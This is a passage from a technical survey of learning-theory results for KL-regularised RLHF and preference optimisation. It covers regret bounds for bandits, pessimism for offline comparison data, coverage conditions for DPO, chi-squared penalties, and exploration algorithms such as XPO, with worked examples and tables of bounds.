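The bounds above may be loose in every quantity except ε and η. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes most of this looseness in the simplest case, where there are no prompts and K responses, or arms. In each of T rounds, the learner picks one arm and sees a noisy reward whose mean is between 0 and 1. The goal is to keep the regularised regret low over all T rounds.

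KL-UCB averages the rewards seen so far for each arm and adds a bonus of order √(log(TK)/N(a)), where N(a) is how often the learner has tried arm a. It then samples from the Gibbs policy of the resulting estimates. Because these estimates are optimistic, the loss in each round is at most η times the squared error under the learner's current policy. That squared error is of order 1/N(a), up to logarithms. As an arm's count grows, these terms form a harmonic series, and their sum over all arms is about K log T, so the regret is logarithmic. When η is large, the usual analysis without a penalty gives a better bound.

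| Penalty | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, η ≤ √(T/K) | ηK log² T | ηK log(T/(η²K)) |
| Weak, η ≥ √(T/K) | √(KT log T) | √(KT) |

The entries leave out constants and logarithms of K. In the strong-penalty regime, a gap of a log T factor remains. Ji and colleagues suspect it comes from requiring the bound to hold with high probability at every round.

Ji and colleagues needed a new construction for the lower bound, because the standard hard problem for bandits gives a bound that does not grow with K. That problem hides a single good arm among K. Under a strong penalty every good policy stays close to uniform, so it gives that arm a probability of only about 1/K, and missing it adds very little loss. The new construction makes half of the arms uncertain, each slightly better or slightly worse than average. After t rounds the learner is still unsure about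 a constant fraction of them, and the resulting small errors add up to a loss of order ηK/t. The same proof shows that finding an ε-optimal policy takes on the order of ηK/ε samples. For a single prompt, the lower bound of Zhao and colleagues is only η/ε.

They also ran KL-UCB for a million rounds on four arms, with η set to 5, 20, 100 and 500, and then with no penalty. For each setting, they took the worst regret over a range of reward gaps. This regret grew as √T without a penalty, but with one its growth slowed over time, more markedly for smaller η. The boundary √(T/K) is 500 here, so all four finite values of η are at or below it. But log² T is about 190 at a million rounds, so if one drops the constants from both upper bounds, the logarithmic bound is smaller only when η is below about 10.

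These results are for ratings. With comparisons, the factor for the slope of the sigmoid returns. The two regimes do not depend on how the learner gets its data or on the direction of the KL divergence. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds for a fixed dataset that match up to logarithmic factors, with a loss that falls as η/n under a strong penalty and as 1/√n under a weak one. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) obtains the 1/ε rate with the two arguments of the divergence swapped, and the slow rate again returns when the penalty is weak.

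### Is the target simply easier?

In *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026) accept part of the objection that the penalty does not make learning faster and only replaces a hard goal with an easy one. They note that under a strong enough penalty the reference policy may be accurate enough without any data. In the earlier three-response example, the reference policy already met a target of ε = 0.05 at η = 1. They also explain that their 1/ε rate does not contradict the 1/ε² lower bound for problems without a penalty, because the two concern different objectives.

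A strong KL penalty leaves less for training to gain, so the loss should be measured against that gain. When η is small, the optimal policy's advantage over the reference policy is about ηV/2, where V is the variance of the true reward over the reference policy's responses. If the learner may lose a fraction ρ of that gain, then ε = ρηV/2. The number of labels scales as η/ε, which equals 2/(ρV) and does not depend on η. Cutting the loss from 10% of the gain to 1% therefore takes ten times as many labels, however strong the penalty, whereas at a 1/ε² rate it would take a hundred times as many. The smaller gain does not explain the better exponent, which comes from the curvature that the penalty adds to the objective. At any fixed η, Xiong and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues bound the suboptimality for the same objective, which developers already use for other reasons.

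This reply doesn't help someone who cares only about reward and uses the penalty to learn faster. Ji and colleagues warn that an algorithm with logarithmic regularised regret may still do poorly on ordinary regret. Weakening the penalty brings the two objectives closer together but loses the fast rate. If the reference policy gives the best response probability p, the optimal regularised policy can fall short of the highest reward by up to log(1/p)/η. For p = 0.1, guaranteeing a shortfall below 0.001 for any rewards requires an η of about 2,300. At ε = 0.001, η/ε is then 2.3 million, while 1/ε² is one million, so the slow rate applies. Liu likewise concludes that, with a uniform reference policy, using the penalty only to approximate the unpenalised optimum brings back the 1/ε² rate.

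## Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

A developer with a fixed dataset cannot ask the oracle to compare new pairs of responses. Theorists usually assume that both responses in each of the n comparisons are independent draws from the reference policy. Training towards the Gibbs policy of the maximum-likelihood reward can then fail badly if that policy favours responses unlike those in the data.

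### Why the estimated reward misleads the policy

A response can have a high estimated reward because it is good or because the estimate is too high. The Gibbs policy raises its probability in either case, so the trained policy produces overestimated responses more often than the reference policy. Suppose the errors Δ over the reference policy's responses are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and are independent of the true rewards. Multiplying probabilities by exp(ηΔ) shifts the mean error to ηs². At η = 10 and s = 0.2, a reward model with no bias on the reference policy's responses overstates the trained policy's reward by 0.4 on average.

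Xiong and colleagues trace the difficulty to the term E_π̂[Δ] in the loss. The policy π̂ and the error Δ depend on the same dataset, so a bound on the error under a policy chosen in advance does not apply to π̂.

Overoptimisation occurs when the learned reward keeps rising during training while the true quality of the answers falls. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, because the dataset does not cover all the responses the policy could choose. A reward model can therefore do well on held-out comparisons from the same source and still steer the policy towards worse answers.

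### Subtracting the uncertainty

The standard remedy is pessimism, which lowers the estimated reward wherever data are scarce. Xiong and colleagues' offline algorithm does this for a reward that is linear in d features:

1. Fit θ̂ by maximum likelihood and build the matrix Σ_D from the feature differences in the data.
2. Choose a reference vector ν, usually the average features of the reference policy's responses. Comparisons measure only differences in reward, so the uncertainty of one response has to be relative to something.
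3. For each response compute Γ(x,a) = √((φ(x,a) − ν)ᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ (φ(x,a) − ν)), the uncertainty factor from the earlier error bound, with φ(x,a) − ν as the feature difference.
4. Set a width b of order √((d + log(1/δ))/γ² + λB²), the square root of the in-sample error bound given earlier. With probability at least 1 − δ, every response's estimated reward relative to ν is then within bΓ(x,a) of the truth.
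5. Subtract the uncertainty, either from each response's reward or from the value of the policy as a whole.

In the per-response form, the learner replaces the fitted reward by r̂(x,a) = ⟨θ̂, φ(x,a)⟩ − bΓ(x,a) and outputs the Gibbs policy of r̂. For any comparison policy π,

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2b E_π[Γ(x,a)] − (1/η) KL(π‖π̂).

Relative to ν, r̂ never exceeds the true reward, so E_π̂[Δ] cannot be positive. The remaining term, the underestimate under π, is at most 2bΓ, with up to bΓ from the estimation error and bΓ from the deduction. The uncertainty now matters only on the responses of π, a policy that does not depend on the data.

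In the whole-policy form, the learner maximises the estimated regularised value minus b times the uncertainty of the policy's average features. The guarantee becomes

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2b √((E_π[φ] − ν)ᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ (E_π[φ] − ν)).

By Jensen's inequality, the uncertainty in this bound is never larger than the average in the per-response bound, and it can be much smaller. For example, if a policy splits its probability evenly between responses with features ν + z and ν − z, any overestimate of one is an equal underestimate of the other, so the whole-policy penalty is zero, while the per-response form penalises both. If ν is the average feature vector of the reference policy, setting π = π0 makes the whole-policy bound zero, so the learned policy is at least as good as the reference policy however poor the data.

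The per-response form is still easier to use, because its output is another reward function that unmodified PPO can train on. Xiong and colleagues also build it into direct preference optimisation by adding b[Γ(winner) − Γ(loser)] inside the sigmoid. When the winner is the more uncertain response, this margin explains part of the preference, so training raises the winner's probability less.

Γ has no exact formula for neural networks. Xiong and colleagues describe a heuristic by Coste and colleagues, who trained five reward models and subtracted a multiple of the variance of their rewards from the average reward. This reduced overoptimisation considerably. However, five networks trained on similar data can make the same mistake, so a small variance does not guarantee a small error.

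### A good response that is missing from the data

Suppose one prompt has four possible responses. The reference policy gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.6, 0.398, 0.001 and 0.001, and their true rewards are 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 0. With 100 comparisons, the chance that neither C nor D appears is about 67%. If this happens, and the data determine the rewards of A and B exactly, the likelihood is the same whatever rewards the learner assigns to C and D.

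In their 2026 paper on fixed datasets, Ji and colleagues give an unseen response an estimated reward of 0 and subtract a penalty of 1. Their learner uses ratings, but the same rule works for comparisons and gives both C and D a reward of −1. The table compares this reward with other guesses at η = 10.

| Rewards assigned to C and D | Probability of C | Probability of D | True regularised value |
|---|---|---|---|
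| 1 and 0 (correct) | 0.258 | 0.00001 | 0.445 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.00001 | 0.258 | 0.187 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.205 | 0.205 | 0.263 |
| −1 and −1 (pessimistic) | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.415 |
| No training | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.320 |

The pessimistic policy picks B 93% of the time and A 7%. It loses 0.030 by missing C, but still achieves about three quarters of the possible improvement. Both wrong guesses leave the model worse than it was before training. Assigning 0.5 to both unseen responses would do as well as pessimism (0.416), but nothing in the likelihood leads a reward model to that guess.

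Pessimism does not always rule out an unseen response. In a linear model, the uncertainty about a response depends on its features, so if C's features were a combination of A's and B's, comparisons between A and B could show that C is good.

### How coverage affects the number of labels

The example is difficult because the optimal policy uses C 258 times as often as the reference policy does. The largest such ratio over all prompts and responses,

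C* = max π*(a|x) / π0(a|x),

is one measure of single-policy concentrability. The other is the ratio of errors mentioned earlier. Its square, D²(x,a), is the largest possible value, over pairs of candidate rewards g and h, of

(g(x,a) − h(x,a))² / E_{π0}[(g − h)²].

D*² is the average of D²(x,a) over the optimal policy's responses, while D²_max, an all-policy condition, is the maximum of D²(x,a) over all responses. If each response in the example has its own unrelated reward, D*² is 259 and D²_max is 1,000. Both can be far smaller when responses share features.

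Xiong and colleagues' 1/ε² rate requires the data to cover only the comparison policy. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) proved a 1/ε rate, but it requires coverage of all policies. In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) obtain 1/ε under single-policy coverage. Their algorithm again applies pessimism to each response separately, and the improvement comes from the proof.

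The proof relies on the fact, noted earlier, that a learner who only underestimates rewards needs a small error only under π*. Along the path from π* to π̂, E_{π_t}[Δ²] changes at the rate η times the covariance of Δ² and Δ, which cannot be positive when Δ ≤ 0 everywhere. The earlier bound therefore becomes

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ η E_{π*}[Δ²].

The error is at most twice the penalty. If the penalty is 0.01 on every response that π* uses, the older argument bounds the loss by 0.02, while this one bounds it by 10 × 0.02² = 0.004 when η = 10.

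Zhao and colleagues also prove that in the worst case the sample size must grow in proportion to C*. Their upper bound contains D*² instead, and neither measure bounds the other up to a constant, so a gap remains between the upper and lower bounds. The main theorems are for ratings, and an extension to Bradley–Terry comparisons gives similar rates.

Ji and colleagues close the gap between the upper and lower bounds for ratings when there are S prompts and A responses with unrelated rewards. The general upper bound is too large by a factor of about SA in this case, because its penalty has to allow for every function in the class at once. Ji and colleagues instead subtract a penalty of √(4 log(2SA/δ)/N(x,a)), where N(x,a) is the number of ratings of response a to prompt x. Standard techniques did not give a sharp enough lower bound for a weak KL penalty, so they used a new construction in which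 several responses tie for best.

The table gives the number of labels needed, leaving out constants and logarithms. N is the covering number of the reward class.

| Setting | Coverage condition | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, linear reward, comparisons (Xiong and colleagues) | Comparison policy, in feature space | d/ε² times a coverage constant | None given |
| KL, general rewards (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) | All policies, D²_max | η D²_max log N / ε | η log N / ε |
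| KL, general rewards (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) | Optimal policy, D*² above and C* below | η D*² log N / ε | η C* log N / ε |
| KL, separate rewards, η ≤ 1/ε (Ji and colleagues) | Optimal policy, C* | η SA C* / ε | η SA C* / ε |
| KL, separate rewards, η ≥ 1/ε (Ji and colleagues) | Optimal policy, C* | SA C* / ε² | SA C* / ε² |
| α-strongly convex divergence (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) | None | η log N / (αε) | η log N / (αε) |
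| Forward KL, general rewards (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) | Optimal policy, C* and D*² | η C* D*² log N / ε | None given |
| Forward KL, separate rewards (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) | Optimal policy, C* | η SA C*² / ε | η SA / ε |

These are worst-case figures. In the example, SA C* is about 1,030, so the figure for ε = 0.01 at η = 10 is about a million ratings, but the pessimistic policy was within 0.03 of the optimum after 100 comparisons. The theoretical penalties are also large. With four responses and δ = 0.05, the penalty is still 0.45 for a response with 100 ratings.

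### Other divergences change what the data must cover

An f-divergence penalty has the form (1/η) E_{π0}[f(π/π0)], where f is convex. The KL penalty used so far, often called reverse KL, has f(z) = z log z, whose curvature falls towards zero as z grows. The chi-squared divergence has f(z) = (z − 1)²/2, whose curvature is always 1, so it is strongly convex with α = 1. When f is α-strongly convex, Zhao and colleagues (2025) show that the loss is at most of order (η/α) E_{π0}[Δ²]. This bound averages the squared error over responses from the reference policy, which also produced the responses in the data, so the learner needs neither a coverage condition nor pessimism.

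This makes the optimal policy use a missing response less, as the four-response example shows at η = 10, but it does not make that response any easier to learn about.

| Penalty | Probability of C under the optimal policy | Ratio to the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.0075 | 7.5 |
| Reverse KL, KL(π‖π0) | 0.258 | 258 |
| Forward KL, KL(π0‖π) | 0.845 | 845 |

The same η gives different strengths of regularisation under different divergences, and the ratio also grows differently with η. For rewards between 0 and 1, the reverse-KL ratio can be as large as e^η, while the chi-squared ratio never exceeds 1 + η. In simulations with linear rewards and a test on images of handwritten digits, Zhao and colleagues found that poor coverage increased the loss under reverse KL but made little difference under chi-squared once the sample was moderately large.

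Forward KL mainly penalises a policy for abandoning responses that the reference policy produces. The optimal policy is π0(a|x)/(η(λ_x − r(x,a))), where the constant λ_x exceeds every reward for that prompt and makes the probabilities sum to 1. If λ_x is just above the best reward, a rare response can receive most of the probability, as C does here. Zhao and colleagues (2026) handle this with pessimism, but their upper bound for separate rewards contains C*², while the corresponding lower bound contains no coverage factor. Forward KL also stays finite when a policy produces responses that the reference policy never would. With η above 1, the optimal policy may then depend on rewards that cannot be learned from any amount of data, unless the learner excludes such responses or the rewards share structure.

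### Why direct preference optimisation needs every response covered

As explained earlier, direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It treats (1/η) log(π(a|x)/π0(a|x)) as an implicit reward and fits the policy by maximising

Σ log σ( (1/η) [ log(π(a_w|x)/π0(a_w|x)) − log(π(a_l|x)/π0(a_l|x)) ] ),

where a_w is the winner and a_l the loser of each comparison.

This objective includes only responses in the dataset. Xiong and colleagues show that, even with unlimited data, it determines only the relative probabilities of those responses, not how much probability the policy gives to others. In the four-response example, a policy that gives D 99% and splits the rest between A and B in the right ratio fits the comparisons perfectly, but its regularised value is −0.67, compared with 0.32 for the untrained model.

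Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) give an impossibility result in *The Importance of Online Data*, showing that DPO's implicit reward can be almost exact on the data while the policy's regularised value is −∞. Suppose the reference policy produces only two of three responses, and DPO's implicit rewards for those two are both too low by a small amount u. Their probabilities then sum to e^(−ηu), and the remaining probability, which is 9.5% when η = 10 and u = 0.01, can go to the third response. Because the reference policy never produces that response, the KL divergence is infinite and the regularised value is −∞.

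Song and colleagues prove that DPO's loss is at most of order C_all times the root-mean-square error of its implicit reward, where C_all bounds the ratio π/π0 for every policy and every response. This condition is very strong. A policy can put all its probability on any single response a, so C_all must be at least 1/π0(a|x) for every a. It is therefore at least the number of possible responses, which is enormous for free text.

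A separate reward model weakens the requirement. If its rewards never exceed R in absolute value, the Gibbs policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2ηR, so the ratio has to be bounded only for policies within that divergence. Song and colleagues also point out that PPO draws fresh responses to compute its penalty, whereas DPO applies its penalty only to responses in the dataset.

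HyPO is DPO with an added KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled responses. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred HyPO's summaries to the reference summaries 50.5% of the time, compared with 44.4% for DPO's. HyPO also stayed closer to the starting model. It still scored below published results for PPO, so coverage may not explain the whole difference between DPO and PPO.

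Practitioners have noticed that DPO often lowers the probability of both the winning and the losing responses, so other responses gain probability. Whether this helps depends on how well the model generalises. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses with rewards linear in 16 features and compared only 50 of them. DPO correctly raised the probability of the best response, which was not among the 50. When they gave each of 500 responses its own unrelated reward, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen responses with no evidence that they were good.

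### When a KL penalty is not enough

Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimisation, even with a bounded reward model. In their example, a safe response has reward 0.5 and probability 1/2 under the reference policy. Two rare responses have probability 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of comparisons, and their rewards are 1 and 0. A fourth response has reward 0 and takes the remaining probability. With n = 100, there is a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the learner may then believe that the wrong one is good. The table shows how much reward the learner loses compared with always giving the safe response, not counting the KL penalty.

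| η | Loss with KL | Loss with KL plus chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

With KL regularisation alone, the weight on the bad response grows as e^η/n and soon exceeds the weight on the safe one. A careful choice of η avoids most of the damage in this example, but Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to show that no choice works in general. They also prove that supplementing DPO with ordinary fine-tuning on the reference policy's responses, which others had proposed as a remedy, does not solve the problem.

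The χPO algorithm changes one line of DPO. It replaces log z with z + log z, where z = π(a|x)/π0(a|x), which corresponds to using the chi-squared and KL penalties together. It also clips the difference between the two responses' terms. The chi-squared penalty provides the pessimism, and the KL penalty is needed only to make the DPO-style formula valid.

To see how, let e² be the mean squared error of the estimated reward under the reference policy, and let C^π = E_π[π/π0], which is the chi-squared divergence up to scaling and a constant. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

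E_π|Δ| ≤ √(C^π e²) ≤ C^π/η + ηe²/4.

A penalty of C^π/η therefore covers all but ηe²/4 of the possible overestimate, for every policy at once. A KL penalty cannot do this, because a policy with a moderate KL divergence can still have a very large C^π.

When rewards lie between 0 and R, χPO with a well-chosen η falls short of a comparison policy π by at most the order of

R e^(2R) √(C^π log(|Π|/δ)/n),

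where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. In the earlier four-response example, the policy that always picks B has C^π = 2.5, so χPO can compete with it however little the data say about C and D. The best η depends on C^π, which the learner does not know in advance. A choice based on n alone gives a bound with C^π in place of its square root. The guarantee also requires a Bradley–Terry reward, and Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough for general preferences.

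Zhao and colleagues (2025) get a single-policy guarantee with a KL penalty. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' result because Zhao and colleagues measure the regularised value at a fixed η, whereas Huang and colleagues measure reward alone. To approach the best available reward, a learner must weaken the penalty as data accumulate, and the possible ratio e^(ηR) then grows without limit. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm also subtracts an explicit uncertainty term, which guards against overestimates in place of the KL penalty.

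KL regularisation alone is enough when ηR is small. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, by Ji and colleagues, gives an offline bound that uses no pessimism but contains a factor of e^η. At η = 1 that factor is 2.7, and swapping the rewards of C and D in the four-response example causes a loss of only 0.001. At η = 10 the factor is about 22,000 and the same mistake causes a loss of 0.26. With the common DPO setting of β = 0.1 and a reward range of 5, the factor could reach e^50, so a developer with a fixed dataset would need a stronger penalty, a chi-squared term or a usable estimate of uncertainty.

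## Collecting new comparisons with deliberate exploration

A learner that can send new pairs to the preference oracle does not need data that already cover the good responses. In the four-response example, the reference policy produces the best response, C, once in 1,000 draws. About 60 direct comparisons are enough to separate C from the next best response, B, by two standard errors. A learner that chooses its own pairs can request these straight away. If both responses in every pair come from the reference policy, C appears 60 times only after about 30,000 comparisons.

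Coverage assumptions rule out large errors on the responses that the trained policy favours. New labels can also rule out these errors, because the learner can sample responses from that policy and have them labelled. If a reward estimate is too high, the new labels lower it. The analysis must then count how many such corrections a class of rewards can require.

### A main policy and an enhancer

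Xiong and colleagues analyse an online algorithm that works in batches, much as developers do when they deploy a model, collect labels on its answers and retrain it. The reward is linear in d features. In batch t the learner does the following:

1. Fit θ_t by maximum likelihood to all the comparisons so far. The main policy π_t¹ is the Gibbs policy of this estimate, with no bonus or deduction.
2. Measure how uncertain the reward difference between any policy π and the main policy still is, using u_t(π) = E_x √( (φ(x,π) − φ(x,π_t¹))ᵀ Σ_t⁻¹ (φ(x,π) − φ(x,π_t¹)) ). Here φ(x,π) is the average feature vector of π's responses to x. The matrix Σ_t is built like Σ_D, except that each past batch adds the average of its terms rather than their sum.
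3. Choose a second policy π_t², the enhancer, to make u_t(π) as large as possible subject to (1/η) KL(π‖π_t¹) ≤ b u_t(π). The number b bounds the error of θ_t and is of order √(d/(γ²m)), up to logarithms, where m is the batch size.
4. Draw m prompts, take one response from each policy, and obtain the labels.

After T batches, the learner keeps whichever main policy does best on a validation set.

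In the earlier example, where past pairs differed only in tone, the enhancer would give answers that differ from the main policy's in accuracy. It can try responses that the current estimate rates poorly because the learner never deploys it as the final model. The KL limit lets it move away from the main policy only as far as the possible gain in information justifies.

The limit also benefits users who see both responses, because it implies that the enhancer's value is at most about 2b u_t(π_t²) below the main policy's. When the learner updates after every comparison, the regret averaged over the two policies is therefore still of order (d/γ)√T, up to logarithmic factors.

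### Why about d log d batches are enough

The proof first bounds the loss of the main policy by a quantity that the enhancer controls. Leaving aside sampling error within a batch,

J(π*) − J(π_t¹) ≤ b u_t(π*) − (1/η) KL(π*‖π_t¹).

The term b u_t(π*) is the earlier bound on the error in an estimated reward difference. The left-hand side is never negative, so (1/η) KL(π*‖π_t¹) ≤ b u_t(π*). This is exactly the enhancer's KL limit, so the optimal policy is always among the candidates in step 3. Since the enhancer maximises the uncertainty, u_t(π*) cannot exceed u_t(π_t²). Writing u_t for the latter gives

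J(π*) − J(π_t¹) ≤ b u_t.

The analysis no longer needs the coverage assumption at this point. The learner does not know π*, but it collects labels on the enhancer's responses, and those labels reduce u_t.

The elliptical potential argument shows that u_t cannot stay large. It follows the determinant of Σ_t, which starts at λ^d. Each batch multiplies the determinant by at least 1 + u_t². Feature differences have length at most 2, so after T batches the trace of the matrix is at most λd + 4T, and its determinant is at most (λ + 4T/d)^d. Taking logarithms,

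Σ_t log(1 + u_t²) ≤ d log(1 + 4T/(λd)).

In at least one batch, the term on the left is no larger than the average, (d/T) log(1 + 4T/(λd)). This average is roughly constant once T reaches about d log T, which is of order d log d, or about 650 batches for d = 100. With λ = 0.1, u_t is then below 1.2 in at least one batch, whereas it could be as high as 6.3 before any data.

The loss in that batch is of order b, so a batch size of m = d/(γ²ε²) brings it down to order ε. Multiplying by the number of batches gives a total of

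d²/(γ²ε²)

comparisons, up to constants and logarithms. One factor of d pays for exploring d directions and sets the number of batches. The other pays for estimating d parameters precisely and sets the batch size.

### From the bound to a labelling budget

The table gives the bound for a few cases, with constants set to 1. The last column also leaves out the logarithm in the number of batches.

| Features d | Bound B on θ | ε | Batches | Comparisons per batch | d²/(γ²ε²) |
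|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 36 | 26,000 | 260,000 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 650 | 260,000 | 26 million |
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 | 650 | 1 million | 103 million |
| 100 | 5 | 0.1 | 650 | 226 million | 23 billion |

With d = 100, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the figure is 26 million comparisons. Multiplying the batch size by the number of batches instead gives about 170 million. Meta collected about 1.4 million new comparisons for LLaMA 2. Xiong and colleagues say that developers typically retrain about once a week. At that rate, 650 batches would take more than twelve years.

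These numbers are no use for deciding how many comparisons to collect. They are large enough for the hardest problem in the class, and they include the overcautious factor 1/γ² discussed earlier. It is also unclear what d should be for a neural network. Setting it to 4,096, the number of features in the last layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, would raise the second row to 43 billion. A target of ε = 0.1 may also be too easy, because with rewards between 0 and 1 the untrained model already meets it whenever η is below 0.8.

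The bound is useful mainly because it contains neither the number of possible responses nor any measure of how well the reference policy covers the good ones. It depends on the complexity of the reward rather than that of the language model, which Xiong and colleagues consider an argument for training a separate reward model. Judging politeness, for instance, may need a far smaller class of functions than writing polite answers. The formula also suggests collecting labels in many batches and updating between them, since comparisons within one large batch cannot be chosen to target what earlier ones left uncertain.

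The theorem guarantees that one of the main policies is good but doesn't identify which one, so the learner also needs validation data to choose among hundreds of candidates. The formula doesn't include this data.

### Optimism and logarithmic regret

The proof above eventually drops the term −(1/η) KL(π*‖π_t¹), so the penalty does nothing to improve the rate. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* obtains a faster rate with an upper-confidence algorithm, the general version of the KL-UCB method that Ji and colleagues analysed for separate arms. In each round it draws one response and receives a rating. It then fits the reward by least squares and adds a bonus

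b_t(x,a) = min(1, β U_t(x,a)),

where U_t is the uncertainty from the definition of the eluder dimension and β is a confidence width. The next response comes from the Gibbs policy of the estimate plus the bonus. With high probability this sum is at least the true reward for every response.

In the four-response example, assigning a reward of 1 to both unseen responses, C and D, made the policy worse than the untrained model. But that policy produces C or D in 41% of rounds, so a learner that can collect new labels soon finds out that C is good and D is not.

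As shown earlier, an optimistic estimate limits the loss in a round to η times the mean squared overestimate under the current policy. The overestimate is at most 2b_t, so the regret is at most

4η Σ_t E[b_t²].

The squared uncertainties sum to at most the eluder dimension d_E, and β² is of order log(|R|T/δ) for a class of |R| rewards. The regret is therefore of order η d_E log(|R|T/δ), which is logarithmic in T apart from any logarithmic factor contained in d_E.

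The older analysis adds up the bonuses rather than their squares. If the bonus in round t is 1/√t, the bonuses add up to about 2,000 over a million rounds, while their squares add up to about 14.

For a linear reward, d_E and the log covering number that replaces log |R| are both of order d, up to logarithmic factors. The number of samples needed is then of order ηd²/ε, compared with d²/ε² in the older analysis.

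The theorem covers ratings, but according to the paper, the method should carry over to comparisons. The paper also proves logarithmic regret for tasks with several steps. Wang and colleagues have since given upper-confidence algorithms for comparisons. They find that the bonus improves the guarantee only when the penalty is weak, and that sampling from the current estimate without a bonus has the tighter bound when the penalty is strong.

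### Optimism inside the DPO loss

KL-UCB needs a bonus for every possible response, which is impractical for text. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, get a similar effect by adding one term to the DPO loss. Their algorithm, XPO, draws one response from the current policy and another, ã, from the reference policy in every round. After receiving the label, it chooses the next policy by minimising

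α Σ_i log π(ã_i|x_i) − ℓ_DPO(π),

where ℓ_DPO is the DPO objective given earlier, computed on the comparisons so far. The first term lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy has produced, and α sets its strength.

It may not be obvious that this amounts to optimism about rewards. To see it, let π be the Gibbs policy of some reward r. Then

−(1/η) log π(ã|x) = (1/η) log Z(x) − r(x,ã) − (1/η) log π0(ã|x).

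The last term does not depend on r. Averaged over the reference policy's responses, the other two terms equal the best regularised value attainable under r minus the reference policy's average reward. Among rewards that fit the labels about equally well, XPO therefore favours the one with the largest predicted improvement over the reference policy. If that prediction is too high, the policy produces the overrated responses, and labelling them corrects the error.

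Online DPO, by comparison, draws both responses from the current policy and has no such term. Xie and colleagues construct a problem with only two responses on which online DPO can stay at least 1/8 short of the optimum for ½e^(η/8) rounds, because the reference policy almost never produces the better response. That is about 134,000 rounds at η = 100 and 36 billion at η = 200. The result requires η above 11.5, so it does not apply when the penalty is strong.

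XPO's guarantee depends on *coverability*,

C_cov = min over μ of max over π, x and a of π(a|x)/μ(a|x),

where π ranges over the learner's policy class and μ over all ways of distributing probability among responses. Ordinary coverage fixes μ to be the reference policy. Coverability only requires that some μ would cover every policy in the class, and the learner need not know which one. In the four-response example the optimal policy uses C 258 times as often as the reference policy does, but C_cov is at most 4, because the uniform distribution gives every response a probability of 1/4.

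For text, the uniform distribution gives only a useless bound, the number of possible responses. C_cov can be much smaller if the policies in the class resemble one another, but it is hard to calculate for a real language model. The number of comparisons XPO needs is of order

(V + R)² e^(4R) C_cov log|Π| / ε²,

up to logarithms, where R is the reward range, V bounds the size of the policies' implicit rewards, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. There is no explicit factor of e^η. The factor e^(4R) is 55 for R = 1 and 485 million for R = 5. Xie and colleagues regarded an exponential factor as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model, but the changing opponent of Chen and colleagues later removed it from a bound of this kind.

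They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three iterations, using labels from a preference model. XPO scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, two tests of chat quality, compared with 27.3 and 24.9 for iterative DPO. Results can vary by 3 to 4 points between random seeds, which is more than either difference, so the experiment is weak evidence that the added term helps.

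### What stands in for uncertainty in practice

The bounds so far cover the number of labels but not the computation needed. For a linear reward, u_t has a formula, but finding the policy that maximises it may still be hard. For neural networks, u_t has no such formula, as in the offline setting, so developers use other methods to make the two responses differ. Xiong and colleagues report that Anthropic paired models saved at different points in training, and that Meta also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

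Another common choice is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the main policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Its KL divergence from the main policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.2 for n = 8. At η = 10 this lowers the regularised value by at most 0.12, so best-of-n keeps the enhancer fairly close to the main policy.

Best-of-n is a poor substitute for the enhancer's other role, which is to find responses whose reward is uncertain. It selects responses with a high estimated reward, whether or not that estimate is uncertain. It also makes any response at most n times as likely as before, so with n = 8 a response of probability 0.001 reaches at most 0.008. Best-of-n can still produce useful training pairs. In the comparison by Xie and colleagues, a model trained on the best and worst of eight responses scored higher than XPO on AlpacaEval 2 (31.7) but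 lower on Arena-Hard (23.1). That model used four times as many generated responses as XPO.

### Few labels can still require many generated responses

Better algorithms cannot remove the computational problem entirely. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count the responses a learner generates separately from those it has rated. The learner knows the features of a response only after generating it. For rewards with a range of 1, they prove that in the worst case any algorithm must either obtain ratings for at least an eighth as many responses as exist or generate at least the order of

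min( e^(d/(2η²)), e^(η/2), C* )

responses, where C* is the largest ratio π*(a|x)/π0(a|x), as before. When d is at least η³, the first term is no smaller than the second and can be ignored.

The hard problem has one prompt and one hidden good response, which the reference policy generates with very low probability. The learner can sample from the reference policy until the response appears, which takes about C* attempts. It can instead try policies with different parameters θ until one favours the response, but the number of directions to try grows exponentially with d. Neither search needs many labels. The difficulty is generating the response, so choosing more carefully which pairs to label would not help.

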